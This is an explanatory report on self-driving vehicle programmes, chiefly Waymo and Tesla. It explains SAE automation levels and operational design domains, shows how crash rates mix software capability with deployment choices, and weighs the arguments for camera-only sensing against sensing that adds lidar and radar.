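# Comparing self-driving programmes: capability, deployment assumptions and claims of readiness

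## What counts as self-driving, and who is building it?

Self-driving vehicles are cars and trucks in which software does some or all of the driving. The best-known developer, Waymo, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Tesla sells software for private cars that can drive on most roads as long as the owner keeps watching, and it has more recently started its own taxi service. Other firms supply carmakers, and at least one automates freight trucks.

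All of these are called self-driving, but SAE International, an association of engineers that writes technical standards for vehicles, advises against the term. The association explains in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) that people use it for a car with no driver present, a car whose occupants are not driving, and a car in which software does any part of the driving. German officials objected to the word on similar grounds. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, Tesla now sells its software in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving, while American buyers still get Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

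The term "autonomous" is no clearer than "self-driving". On 2 December 2026, Tesla announced that its taxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the total included miles that an employee supervised or testing from before paid rides began.

The SAE document, J3016, offers a more exact vocabulary, and most regulators and companies borrow from it. The current edition dates from 2021.

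### The driving task, the fallback and the domain

SAE International divides driving into three kinds of effort. Strategic effort is deciding where to go and when. Tactical effort includes choosing to overtake or change lanes. Operational effort includes braking suddenly and making the small steering corrections that keep a car in its lane. The *dynamic driving task* covers the tactical and operational parts: steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to what is on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination, so a taxi that goes where its passenger asks can still perform the whole task.

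*Fallback* is the response when that task cannot go on as normal, because something has failed or the car is leaving the conditions its makers built it for. A person must then take over the driving, or the person or the system must bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. This could involve pulling on to the shoulder, switching on the hazard lights and calling for help, or in some circumstances stopping in the lane. SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate abilities because a system can drive without being able to perform fallback. For example, software that drives well through a motorway traffic jam may need a person to steer round a crash scene.

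The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which the maker designed the system to work. It can specify places, types of road, speeds, hours and weather, or details such as visible lane markings. One example in J3016 is a vehicle that runs only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. All the conditions have to hold at once, so a taxi designed for dry weather in one city centre is outside its domain when a storm arrives, even if it is still in the city centre.

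J3016 adds in a footnote that a maker may limit the domain for business reasons, such as expected revenue or its approach to risk, as well as for technical ones. An outsider therefore cannot tell from a map of a taxi service why the boundary runs where it does.

### What the levels mean

J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels. Level 0 is ordinary driving, and Level 1 automates either steering or speed. Arguments about self-driving concern Levels 2 to 5.

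At Level 2, the system controls steering and speed together while a human driver supervises at all times. The system cannot recognise or handle some events on the road, so the driver has to respond to them, possibly with no warning. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems. TechSpot reported in August 2026 that Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is also Level 2 (*Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*). Owners remain responsible for the car even if they use the system for nearly every journey.

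At Level 3 the system performs the entire driving task within its domain. The person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but has to take over on request, and the system must keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. IIHS describes cars with such systems as very rare.

A Level 4 system does all the driving within its domain and also provides its own fallback, bringing the vehicle to a safe stop if something goes wrong. Nobody has to supervise or be ready to take over, so a passenger can sleep. Waymo's taxis are Level 4.

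A Level 5 system would have no restrictions on its operating domain. It could drive anywhere in its region of the world that a typically skilled person could in the same conditions. It would still be allowed to pull over and wait if it met a white-out snowstorm or a flooded road. No such vehicle exists yet.

SAE International's levels describe how driving is divided between a person and a machine. SAE says they are categories and don't rank systems by merit or sophistication, though people often read the numbers as a score. Airport people movers, which run on enclosed tracks with barriers to keep everything else out, have been at Level 4 for decades because they do their own driving and stopping. A slow shuttle that runs unsupervised along one quiet street can also be Level 4, even though it may be unable to handle a roundabout, a motorway slip road or heavy rain. A good Level 2 car gets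 through all of these on most days, but a person has to supervise it.

Outsiders cannot measure a system's level. The manufacturer assigns it to state how the system and the user are meant to share the driving, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively confirm it. Because the level describes intended roles, a person who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still the one who must respond to a request to take over. A level applies only to the feature in use, and one car may offer several, such as Level 2 on the motorway and Level 4 when parking itself. These roles are technical, while liability for a crash depends on how courts and legislatures define "driver".

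### One trip, made three ways

Suppose a Tesla Model Y makes the same five-mile evening trip across a city three times. Halfway along, a road crew has closed a lane with cones.

On the first trip, the car's owner sits in the driver's seat with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) switched on. The software steers and sets the speed while the owner watches the road. If the car heads for the cones, the owner has to notice and correct it. The owner is the driver for all five miles, even when they don't touch the wheel. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, sorts trips by what the person inside must do. A supervised trip falls under the most demanding heading, "You must drive for the entire trip". Other headings cover trips on which a person drives only if prompted and trips on which nobody inside needs to drive.

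On the second trip the car is a taxi. The customer sits in the back and has no duties, while a company employee watches the system and can stop it or take over. This employee is usually called a safety monitor, or a safety driver if they sit at the wheel. If the software misjudges the cones, the employee steps in, as the owner did on the first trip. Even after a smooth ride, the customer can't tell whether the software would have managed every mile without the employee.

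It is hard to say what level this second trip is. Under J3016, a system that its maker designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 even when a test driver supervises it. Tesla's taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area also carry a safety driver. In *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, Lambert (2026) attributes this to California's rules and to Tesla's reluctance to share the data the state requires for anything above Level 2. On that account, two taxis with employees at the wheel could drive identically but have different levels because their makers declared different ones.

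On the third trip no driver or monitor is aboard. The car carries only the customer, or nobody if it is on its way to a pick-up. The system has to find its own way through the cones, stop safely, or get help from a distance. In remote assistance, a distant person gives information or advice to the system, which still does the driving; J3016's example is a new path round roadworks. In remote driving, the distant person does the steering and braking. "Driverless" therefore means only that no driver or monitor is in the car, and any number of people may be watching from elsewhere.

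The three trips differ in who has to deal with the cones, though on an uneventful evening they would look much the same to a pedestrian.

### The developers

Waymo and Tesla supply most of the public evidence in the United States. Waymo runs taxis that carry customers with no employee in the car. It counted 14 cities with such trips when it admitted its first public riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, and Las Vegas followed in September 2026 (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*).

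Tesla has two products that are easy to confuse. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is for owners, while Robotaxi is a ride-hailing service that uses the Model Y and the Cybercab, a two-seater without pedals or a steering wheel. *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (Tesla, 2026) dates the first unsupervised Robotaxi rides in Dallas and Houston to April 2026, and Tesla added three Florida cities in July (Tesla, 2026). The company intends to bring the two products together. *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* (Mehrotra, 2026) gives the second quarter of 2027 as the target for the first customers' cars to join the fleet. According to Lambert, those cars would drive unsupervised only where Robotaxi already operates, so they would be much more limited than a private car that could drive anywhere while its owner slept.

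The table compares these programmes with seven others. The entries for Waymo and Tesla are current to late 2026. Those from Zoox down are current to the end of 2025 and may be out of date, particularly on the human role.

| Programme | Product | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Taxi service in chosen US cities | Passengers only on public rides |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Driver assistance for customers' own cars | Owner supervises at all times |
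| Tesla Robotaxi | Taxi service in parts of several US cities | No employee aboard on unsupervised rides; safety driver in the Bay Area |
| Zoox (owned by Amazon) | Taxi service in a purpose-built vehicle with no steering wheel | Passengers only on public rides |
| Wayve (UK) | Driving software for carmakers and taxi fleets | Driver supervises in the planned consumer product; safety drivers in trials |
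| Mobileye (Israel) | Chips, sensors and software for carmakers | Driver supervises in cars on sale; safety drivers in taxi trials |
| Baidu Apollo Go (China) | Taxi service, mainly in Chinese cities | Passengers only on its driverless services |
| Pony.ai (China) | Taxi service in large Chinese cities; trucks | Passengers only in permitted taxi areas |
| WeRide (China) | Taxis and minibuses in China and abroad | Varies by city, from safety driver to passengers only |
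| Aurora (US) | Automated freight trucks on routes in Texas | System drives; an observer may ride in the cab |

Some rows in the table describe a service that a company operates itself, and others describe a component that it sells. The human role also varies within a single company, as Tesla's two rows show. A comparison involving "Tesla's system" or "WeRide's system" therefore needs to specify the product, the city and who is aboard.

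Waymo's taxis and Tesla's owner software are hard to compare. In October 2026 Waymo described its Las Vegas service area as 24 square miles. Its taxis operate there with no one at the wheel, so each completed trip is some evidence that they can drive unsupervised in that area. But those trips provide very little evidence of how the software would do on a mountain road in Montana, where Waymo has not chosen to send it. Tesla counts more than three million of its cars in the United States, with some in every state, and owners who have the software can use it across most of the road network. But a person supervises every trip, so a safe arrival reflects both the software's driving and that person's supervision.

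Waymo's system needs no driver and a Tesla goes nearly everywhere, so either company can look far ahead to someone who has seen only its cars. Ranking the two would require knowing how often each would fail on the same roads, in the same conditions, with no human to help, and how much of the visible difference comes from each company's decisions about where to drive and who should be watching.

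## How can capability be told apart from choices about deployment?

A crash rate seems to measure how well a system drives, but it also reflects decisions that the operator made. Suppose that a *failure* means any event that would end in a crash if no human stepped in. The number of crashes per million miles then depends on four things:

1. how often the system fails in each kind of condition, such as a quiet suburb, a motorway or a wet city centre at night;
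2. the mix of conditions it meets;
3. the share of failures that a human catches, whether from inside the car or from a distance;
4. the risk that the operator accepts.

A system's capability is measured only by its failure rate in each driving condition, but its crash rate also depends on where it drives and how many failures a human catches. If a system drives a share *m* of its miles in one condition, fails *f* times per million miles there, and has a human who catches a share *c* of those failures, that condition adds *m* × *f* × (1 − *c*) crashes per million miles to the overall crash rate. The overall rate is the sum over all conditions.

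Accepted risk influences every term in the sum, although it is not a term itself. An operator willing to accept more crashes can start service on harder roads, remove the supervisor sooner, or set the car to pull into smaller gaps in traffic.

### Two equal systems

Two hypothetical systems, A and B, drive equally well. Without human help, each would crash once per million easy miles and once per 10,000 hard miles. A's operator runs it driverless and only on easy miles, so it crashes once per million miles.

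B's operator sends it everywhere, and 10% of its miles are hard. In a million miles, B fails 0.9 times on the 900,000 easy miles and 10 times on the 100,000 hard ones, for a total of 10.9 failures. B also has a supervisor who catches 95% of failures. The remaining 5% result in 0.545 crashes per million miles.

| System | Failures per million miles | Share a human catches | Crashes per million miles |
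|---|---|---|---|
| A, easy miles only | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| B, 10% hard miles, no supervisor | 10.9 | 0% | 10.9 |
| B, 10% hard miles, supervisor | 10.9 | 95% | 0.545 |
| B made twice as bad, supervisor | 21.8 | 95% | 1.09 |

Two equally capable systems have produced three different crash rates. B looks nearly twice as safe as A with its supervisor and almost eleven times as dangerous without one. If B were twice as likely to fail on every road, its supervised crash rate would rise to 1.09 per million miles, about the same as A's, even though B would be twice as likely as A to fail on any given street.

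The original B would also have a crash rate of 1.09 if its supervisor caught 90% of failures instead of 95%. An outsider who sees only the crash rate can't tell worse software from a less attentive supervisor. The mix of roads matters as much. If A's operator moved 1% of its miles onto hard roads, A's crash rate would almost double, to 1.99, with no change to the software.

### Putting numbers on the parts

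Where people drive can greatly affect how often they crash. Waymo publishes crash rates for human drivers in the areas its taxis serve. In an earlier edition of that data, human drivers had 2.04 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 7.91 in San Francisco, while Waymo's taxis had 0.58 and 0.88. The company could therefore lower its overall crash rate by moving taxis from San Francisco to Phoenix. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes more generally that a count of crashes or disengagements is not an estimate of risk until someone defines the driving it came from. A system that operates in more varied places can have more failures without being less reliable.

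The share of failures that a human catches is harder to find, because crash totals reflect the performance of both the supervisor and the software. When Tesla's Austin taxis still carried monitors, the company had not released data on how often the monitors took control, according to ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble*.

Waymo once published enough data to calculate the share of contacts that its operators prevented. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. The cars had 19 real contacts with other road users, some as slight as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo simulated what its software would have done in the next few seconds. The simulated car made contact in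 27 cases, so the operators averted 27 of 46 contacts, or 59%. Without them, the same software on the same roads would have had about 7.5 contacts per million miles instead of 3.1.

That estimate rests on Waymo's model of how other drivers would have reacted, and Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive. The share also depends on the type of collision. They class 14 of the 16 rear-end contacts as real and 14 of the 15 angled ones, which are typical of junctions, as simulated. This makes sense because an operator can brake for a car that pulls out ahead but can do little about one coming up behind. The flat 95% in the invented example is therefore a simplification.

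The rate at which drivers take over also doesn't show how often an unsupervised car would crash. In Waymo's simulations, more than 99.9% of disengagements would have led to no contact. In 2025 Fortune described a tracker on which volunteer Tesla drivers logged a critical disengagement about every 340 miles. Those drivers logged only serious disengagements, so a larger share would probably have ended in a crash than in Waymo's simulations, but nobody simulated what would have happened next.

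Taking the human out of the car doesn't necessarily end human involvement, because someone may still step in remotely. According to *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025), automated systems struggle most with unpredictable situations, such as temporary changes to the road, and remote human drivers handle these better. A company that combines automation with remote drivers can widen its operational design domain and serve more streets with the same software, so its service area partly reflects its staffing.

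Accepted risk is the hardest part to observe. In May 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Avride, a developer with test cars in Dallas and Austin. NHTSA had identified 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Some of the cars had changed lanes into the path of other vehicles. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the regulator thought the behaviour might indicate both "inappropriate assertiveness" and "insufficient competence". Assertiveness reflects accepted risk and competence reflects capability, but the two can look identical to other drivers, because a car that cuts in may have misjudged the gap or may have judged it correctly and taken it anyway.

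Fleet size also affects how much risk a company will accept. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter of 2026, while Tesla's best week was 558,000. At A's rate of one crash per million miles, Waymo would have about four crashes a week and Tesla about one every two weeks. A company with a large fleet may therefore reject a failure rate that a company with a small fleet would accept, even if their systems drive equally well.

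### Three readings of the gap

Some people think that the visible differences between self-driving programmes are mainly differences of capability. The best argument for this comes from Waymo, which says it has tried its rivals' methods. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said that Waymo had tested pure "end-to-end" systems, in which one neural network turns raw sensor data into steering commands, and found that they could not "meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". It had also found that its models' perception was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them missing. If Waymo is right, a company that relies on cameras and a single network keeps a human in the loop out of necessity rather than choice.

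Crash reports offer some support. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter article critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) found five reports of Tesla taxis crashing while a remote employee was driving them. In four, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the employee took over. None of more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox described a remote employee driving. However, I would expect a stark contrast even between equally capable systems, because a company that doesn't let remote staff drive can't have that kind of crash.

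If the gap between programmes reflects capability, it should remain when their operators make the same deployment choices. A weaker system operating in the same service area as a stronger one, with no more human help, would crash more often. Better software would close the gap, but new permits or a bigger budget would not.

Others attribute most of the difference to deployment assumptions. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* makes the best case that the technology is not so different. Waymo's commercial fleet runs on a large neural network trained end to end, as Tesla's and Wayve's do. Waymo adds a module that combines its sensor data to locate objects quickly and precisely, and it could remove that module if it stopped being useful. The article suggests that the real differences "are smaller than either side wants to admit". The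 remaining difference is that Waymo removed the driver early and stayed on streets it had chosen, while Tesla sold to owners who would supervise the car anywhere.

Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, disagrees. He told Understanding AI that a single-network design makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. The argument is also incomplete, because two systems of similar design can have very different failure rates. Still, the reading can be tested. If it is right, companies' crash rates should converge once they drive the same streets without human help, and service areas should grow when a permit or a policy changes, even if the software doesn't.

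A third possibility is that assumptions about deployment shape capability over time, because a company gets better at the tasks its system must handle without help. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that a system matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving. When a supervisor takes over in an awkward situation, the software doesn't have to resolve it, and its developers have to guess whether it could have. A car with nobody aboard has to recover from its own hesitations and wrong turns, so its developers can see how well it does.

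Tesla has made a similar argument in its own favour. Miller, in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, describes the company's reasoning in 2019 that cheaper cars would be deployed more widely, which would bring in more data, improve the software and sell more cars. At that point Tesla had over a billion miles from cars with Autopilot, its earlier driver-assistance system, while Waymo had about 10 million. The two companies disagree about whether supervised miles can teach a system to drive alone, but both claim that an early choice about deployment leads to a later difference in capability. Both also have a commercial interest in the argument. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour Waymo's head start.

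If Waymo's account is right, a company that has just removed its human monitors should do well at ordinary driving and badly in situations where the monitors used to step in, then improve as it drives more miles without them. If Tesla's account is right, the company with the largest supervised fleet should need relatively few driverless miles to catch up.

### Same streets, nobody aboard

The best way to tell whether capability or deployment choices explain a gap between programmes is to compare their driverless results in the same domain. The mix of conditions is then the same and no human is in the car, so any remaining difference would come from capability, accepted risk or remote assistance. If the driverless results show no gap, that would suggest deployment choices are the explanation, while a persistent gap would point to capability. A gap that narrows as the newer programme drives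 more would suggest that it is learning from driving without a human in the car.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) came close to separating capability from deployment choices. It compared Waymo with Cruise, which was then General Motors' taxi company, when both were running driverless cars in San Francisco. It excluded freeways and used Uber drivers in the city as a benchmark. Waymo's cars crashed less often per million miles than the Uber drivers, and Cruise's crashed more often. Choices about which city to drive in, or whether to carry a supervisor, cannot explain that difference. This is some evidence that driverless programmes can differ in capability, though the two may still have differed in hours, neighbourhoods or boldness, and the samples were too small for firm conclusions about either company's safety.

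Waymo and Tesla can now be compared in a similar way in Austin. Lambert reports that Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles there with no monitor aboard in one week of October 2026, while Waymo averaged about 406,000 a week from April to June. Waymo's total is still much larger. It had driven 21 million driverless miles in Austin by the end of June, while Motorhead reports that Tesla's driverless fleet had covered nearly 2 million miles in all by the end of September.

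Small mileage totals do little to separate capability from deployment choices. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla's AI chief cited more than 380,000 such miles in July. Whatever counts as notable, a system that averages one crash per million miles would have about a two-in-three chance of driving 380,000 miles without a crash. A system with twice that crash rate would still have a nearly even chance.

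Two programmes in the same city may also operate in different domains. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, considers how insurers should price cover for driverless cars in places where the cars have little record. Jang observes that, in the ways that matter for driving, downtown Phoenix resembles downtown Austin more than it resembles its own suburbs. Each software release may also change the risk abruptly, so last year's crash rate may not apply to the current software. A fair test in Austin would compare the programmes' current software on the same types of street at the same times of day.

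An overly cautious car could still score best in a comparison by waiting at every junction, so the comparison should also include trip times and how often the cars block traffic.

### Why a geofence stops where it does

A geofence is a software boundary that keeps cars inside a chosen area. Companies can set geofences for quite different reasons, so Waymo's geofences don't prove that its cars can't drive anywhere else, though its critics tend to treat them as proof.

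A company may have no detailed map of the streets outside its geofence. Miller recounts that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in 2019 that a system which needs such maps will break down when anything changes. Waymo describes its maps as one more input alongside the sensors, and says they speed up validation so that it can carry riders without a driver from the first trip. An unmapped street can be treated as another condition under which to measure the failure rate. If the rate rises sharply there, the geofence marks a limit of capability, though one the company can extend by paying for more mapping; if it barely rises, the company is being careful. Roadworks provide a natural experiment, because they change the street and the map may not yet show the change.

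A missing permit is only weak evidence of what a company's software can do. Tesla cannot offer paid driverless rides in California, while Waymo and Zoox can, but this restriction does not make Tesla's software less capable. Its results on comparable streets in Texas are better evidence of what it could do in California. A company may have decided not to apply for a permit because its evidence is poor, but it may also just not want to hand over the data.

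The location of depots is the clearest case of a pure deployment choice. Taxis need somewhere to charge and staff to clean and repair them, so a street an hour from the nearest depot may not be worth serving, however well the car would handle it. If distance from a depot is the reason for a service area's boundary, the boundary should move when a new depot opens, even if the cars' software stays the same.

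A company may limit where and when its cars drive because the system fails too often outside those limits. Waymo's early driverless service near Phoenix kept to roads with speed limits of 45 mph or below and did not run in heavy rain or dust storms, according to Schwall and colleagues. These restrictions concern the difficulty of the driving, and permit rules or depot locations don't readily explain why a service would stop in a dust storm. But the restrictions don't prove that the cars would have crashed. Waymo may only have lacked enough evidence that they wouldn't, and decided not to take the risk.

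An outsider can sometimes rule out causes by comparing where a company runs its cars with and without a safety monitor. Electrek reported that in early 2026 Tesla was running a single taxi in Austin without a monitor, in a small part of the area its monitored taxis served. A shortage of depots is unlikely to explain the smaller area, because the monitored cars covered the remaining streets from the same city base. Texas had not closed those streets to Tesla's software either. The main difference was whether an employee was there to catch a failure, which suggests that Tesla either expected too many failures outside the smaller area or did not yet know how many to expect.

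## How do the sensors, maps and software differ?

Tesla and Waymo driverless taxis can collect very different information about the same street in Austin. Tesla's Cybercab has eight cameras and no lidar or radar, according to Miller. A Waymo taxi has 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars, and its successor has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to Crypto News Navigator. Waymo also gives its cars a detailed map of the streets they serve, which Tesla considers unnecessary. The companies' software is more alike than their hardware, and both feed the data they collect into large neural networks.

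### What each sensor measures

A camera records the colour and brightness of light. It can capture the words on a sign or the colour of a traffic light, but it doesn't measure distance. A small car nearby and a truck farther off can fill the same part of the image, so software has to infer distance from apparent size, from differences between cameras, or from how the image changes as the car moves. In the 1990s the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns built cars that drove on motorways using only cameras. Miller explains that these cars needed several video frames to judge a distance, which was dangerous when another car suddenly cut in. Modern neural networks still have to estimate distance, but they do it much better.

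Cameras also depend on light from elsewhere. Headlights may not pick out a pedestrian in dark clothes, low sun can wash out the image, and fog or dust can hide the road. Cameras have also missed pale objects against a bright sky. In 2016 and 2019, Teslas on Autopilot drove into the sides of white truck trailers crossing Florida highways, and federal investigators found that the vision systems had failed to detect the trailers.

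A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that comes back after 200 billionths of a second has hit something 30 metres away, and many such measurements form a three-dimensional picture of the street. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works as well at midnight as at noon. However, it cannot distinguish a red traffic light from a green one. The pulses also spread out with distance, so a small object far away may return only a few points.

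Bad weather affects lidar as well. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) compared detectors in bad weather, with several vehicles pooling what they sensed. It scored them on average precision, which rewards finding real objects and penalises false alarms. Three lidar-only detectors scored between 19.6 and 38.3 out of 100, while one that used radar and cameras scored 55.4.

Radar sends out radio waves, which pass through fog, rain and snow far better than light does. It measures speed directly, because a moving object changes the frequency of the wave it reflects (the Doppler effect). But its picture is coarse, so it may show that something ahead is closing at 30 mph without showing what it is.

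### When a second sensor helps

A second sensor is valuable only if it tends to fail at different times from the first. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses have unrelated causes, both sensors will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. But if half of each sensor's misses happen because the pedestrian is behind a parked van, both will miss about one pedestrian in 2,000, which is 500 times as many.

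Camera and lidar detectors often miss the same objects. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector over the same recorded street scenes, which contained 187,544 objects. Both found 37.8% of the objects, only the lidar detector found 22.4%, only the camera detector found 8.6%, and neither found 31.2%. The camera detector therefore missed 53.6% in total and the lidar detector 39.8%. If those misses had been independent, both detectors would have missed about 21% of the objects. The actual share was almost one and a half times that, because some objects are hard for both sensors to detect. A distant pedestrian, for example, returns few laser points and covers few pixels.

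The two sensors complement each other. Adding lidar to the camera raised the share of objects found from 46.4% to 68.8%. The camera contributed most with small objects, as 16.8% of traffic cones were found by the camera alone, compared with 2.9% of trucks. Within ten metres, the two sensors together missed only 5.2% of objects. Because these were research detectors and many of the objects they missed were far away, the percentages don't show how often a commercial taxi overlooks something.

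*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) argues that engineers should judge spare equipment by the failures it covers, not by the number of sensors. A second forward camera helps if a stone cracks the first one's lens, but low sun will blind both. A car also needs less equipment if its makers expect it to pull over after a fault than if they expect it to carry on to its destination. A Level 2 car relies on its driver to take over, so its maker can reasonably fit fewer sensors than the maker of a Level 4 taxi.

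### Waymo's case that cameras fall short

Waymo put sensors first among the ten lessons it published in August 2026. The company accepts that cameras are excellent, but says safe driverless service at scale also requires lidar and radar. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) reported the same month on a talk in which Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, explained why.

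Dolgov accepted the best-known argument for camera-only systems, that people drive with their eyes. He agreed that this makes cameras a reasonable choice for a company that wants roughly human performance or a driver-assistance product. But for a car that must drive alone and do much better than a person, he said, weak sensing produces a safety curve that "flattens out way too early". Each further "nine" of reliability, such as the step from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much effort as the one before. A camera-only system could therefore improve quickly at first and perform impressively in a demonstration, but level off before it was safe enough to run without a driver.

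Dolgov showed recordings to support this. In a Phoenix dust storm, the camera image was almost blank, while the lidar clearly showed a pedestrian at the roadside. In other clips, people climbed over a concrete barrier on to a road at night, and children chased dogs across an unlit street. When a tree branch got stuck over a sensor on another Waymo car and the wipers couldn't clear it, the car used its remaining sensors to drive back to the depot.

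In the branch example, one sensor stands in for another, but Dolgov said that in ordinary driving the sensors are "not backups to each other". Waymo's software combines their data into one picture, in which the camera can supply an object's colour, the lidar its position and the radar its speed. CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) quotes Dolgov as acknowledging that more sensors bring "higher complexity" as well as "higher performance".

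In the recordings, lidar detects people whom a camera misses, but a camera-only car might have avoided hitting them by slowing down when its view got worse. Miller notes that human drivers slow down in glare and that camera-only systems should too, whereas a car with lidar can keep up its speed. If camera-only cars did this, the camera's weakness would lead to slower trips or a narrower operational design domain instead of more crashes.

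Waymo also says its 200 million driverless miles make the need for lidar clear. But every one of those miles used the full set of sensors, so they can't show what would have happened without lidar. The company's internal tests with sensors removed are more relevant, but Axios reported no figures from them.

### Tesla's case that cameras suffice

Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Its argument for relying on cameras has changed little since 2019, when Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, pointed out that engineers had designed roads for human eyes. Signs, signals and lane markings all convey information through visible light. According to Miller, Karpathy called lidar a "crutch" that gives developers a false sense of progress, because a car may measure the shape of the objects around it and still fail to identify them.

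Ashok Elluswamy, who now runs Tesla's self-driving software, has described autonomy as a problem of AI, not sensors. In July 2026 he told investors that cameras alone had proved enough for safe, comfortable and affordable driverless travel, without lidar, radar or detailed maps (transcript in Sina Finance, *Full text*, 2026). DSHR's Blog (2026) reproduces a press column in which he attributes the opposite view to "so-called experts". His evidence was the 380,000 miles Tesla's cars had driven without a monitor. That mileage shows that a camera-only car can complete driverless trips, but not that its safety will keep improving.

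Elon Musk said on the same call that the remaining constraint on the taxi service was reaching 99.999% reliability. Musk and Dolgov describe the difficulty in almost the same way, but disagree about whether better software can make a camera-only car that reliable. If Dolgov is right, new versions of Tesla's software should keep improving in clear daylight while failures in glare, dust and darkness stop falling, whereas if Elluswamy is right, failures should fall in all these conditions.

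There is already some evidence of the difficulty. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving could detect that its view had deteriorated and respond properly. The investigation covered about 2.4 million Teslas and followed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Four crashes can't establish a rate, and these happened with owners supervising and with older software, but they occurred in the conditions that Dolgov says are hardest for cameras.

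Tesla's economic argument was strongest in 2019. Miller estimates that a Waymo car then carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers, while Tesla's equipment added perhaps $2,000 to a car. The gap has narrowed. Electrek has heard that Waymo will soon pay about $60,000 for a complete taxi, including the vehicle, and puts Tesla's remaining advantage at roughly $20,000 per car. If a taxi lasts 300,000 miles, that is about seven cents a mile, but $20,000 would be a large part of the price of a family car. Cameras alone therefore make more commercial sense for a company that sells to private owners than for one that only runs taxis.

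The other argument is about sensors that disagree, as when the radar detects a stationary object ahead but the camera shows an empty road. Always relying on the radar makes the car brake for bridges and drink cans, but the radar adds nothing if the car always relies on the camera. According to Finviz, Musk has said that switching off the radar in Teslas made them safer.

Research confirms that an extra sensor can do harm. *RAF* (2026) added a camera to a system that already had lidar and radar. This helped in normal weather, but in one version it made three-dimensional detection worse in five of seven kinds of bad weather, because the camera images were so degraded that they acted as noise. A version that learned how much weight to give each image did worse than without the camera in only two. Better software therefore reduced the problem without removing the sensor. The unreliable sensor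 was also the camera, which Tesla kept. Adding lidar to a system with a camera and radar raised its detection score in adverse weather from 41.5 to 66.4.

### Tests that change only the sensors

Comparing Waymo's cars with Tesla's can't isolate the effect of lidar, because the companies also differ in software, maps and training data. Academic researchers can hold those things fixed. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) trained one driving network three times with each of four sets of sensors and tested each version in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The driving score multiplies the share of the route the car completes by a penalty for crashes and traffic violations, and a perfect score is 100.

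| Sensors | Score on 150-metre routes | Short routes driven without an infraction | Score on 2-kilometre routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 91.6 | 79.5% | 43 ± 1 |
| Cameras and lidar | 94.7 | 85.6% | 52 ± 7 |
| Cameras and radar | 94.2 | 85.3% | 52 ± 1 |
| Cameras, lidar and radar | 95.0 | 84.3% | 54 ± 5 |

Adding either lidar or radar raised the score by about nine points on the longer routes, and adding both raised it little more. Radar did as well as lidar, which is some evidence against Tesla's decision to remove the radar it used to fit.

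However, improvements to the software made a bigger difference. On the longer routes, the researchers' previous model scored 23 with lidar, while the new one scored 43 with cameras alone. The new model had a better design, better training examples and cameras that covered the full circle around the car. This somewhat supports Elluswamy's view that AI is the main problem. But the new model still did better with more sensors, so the result doesn't show that sensors stop mattering once the AI is good.

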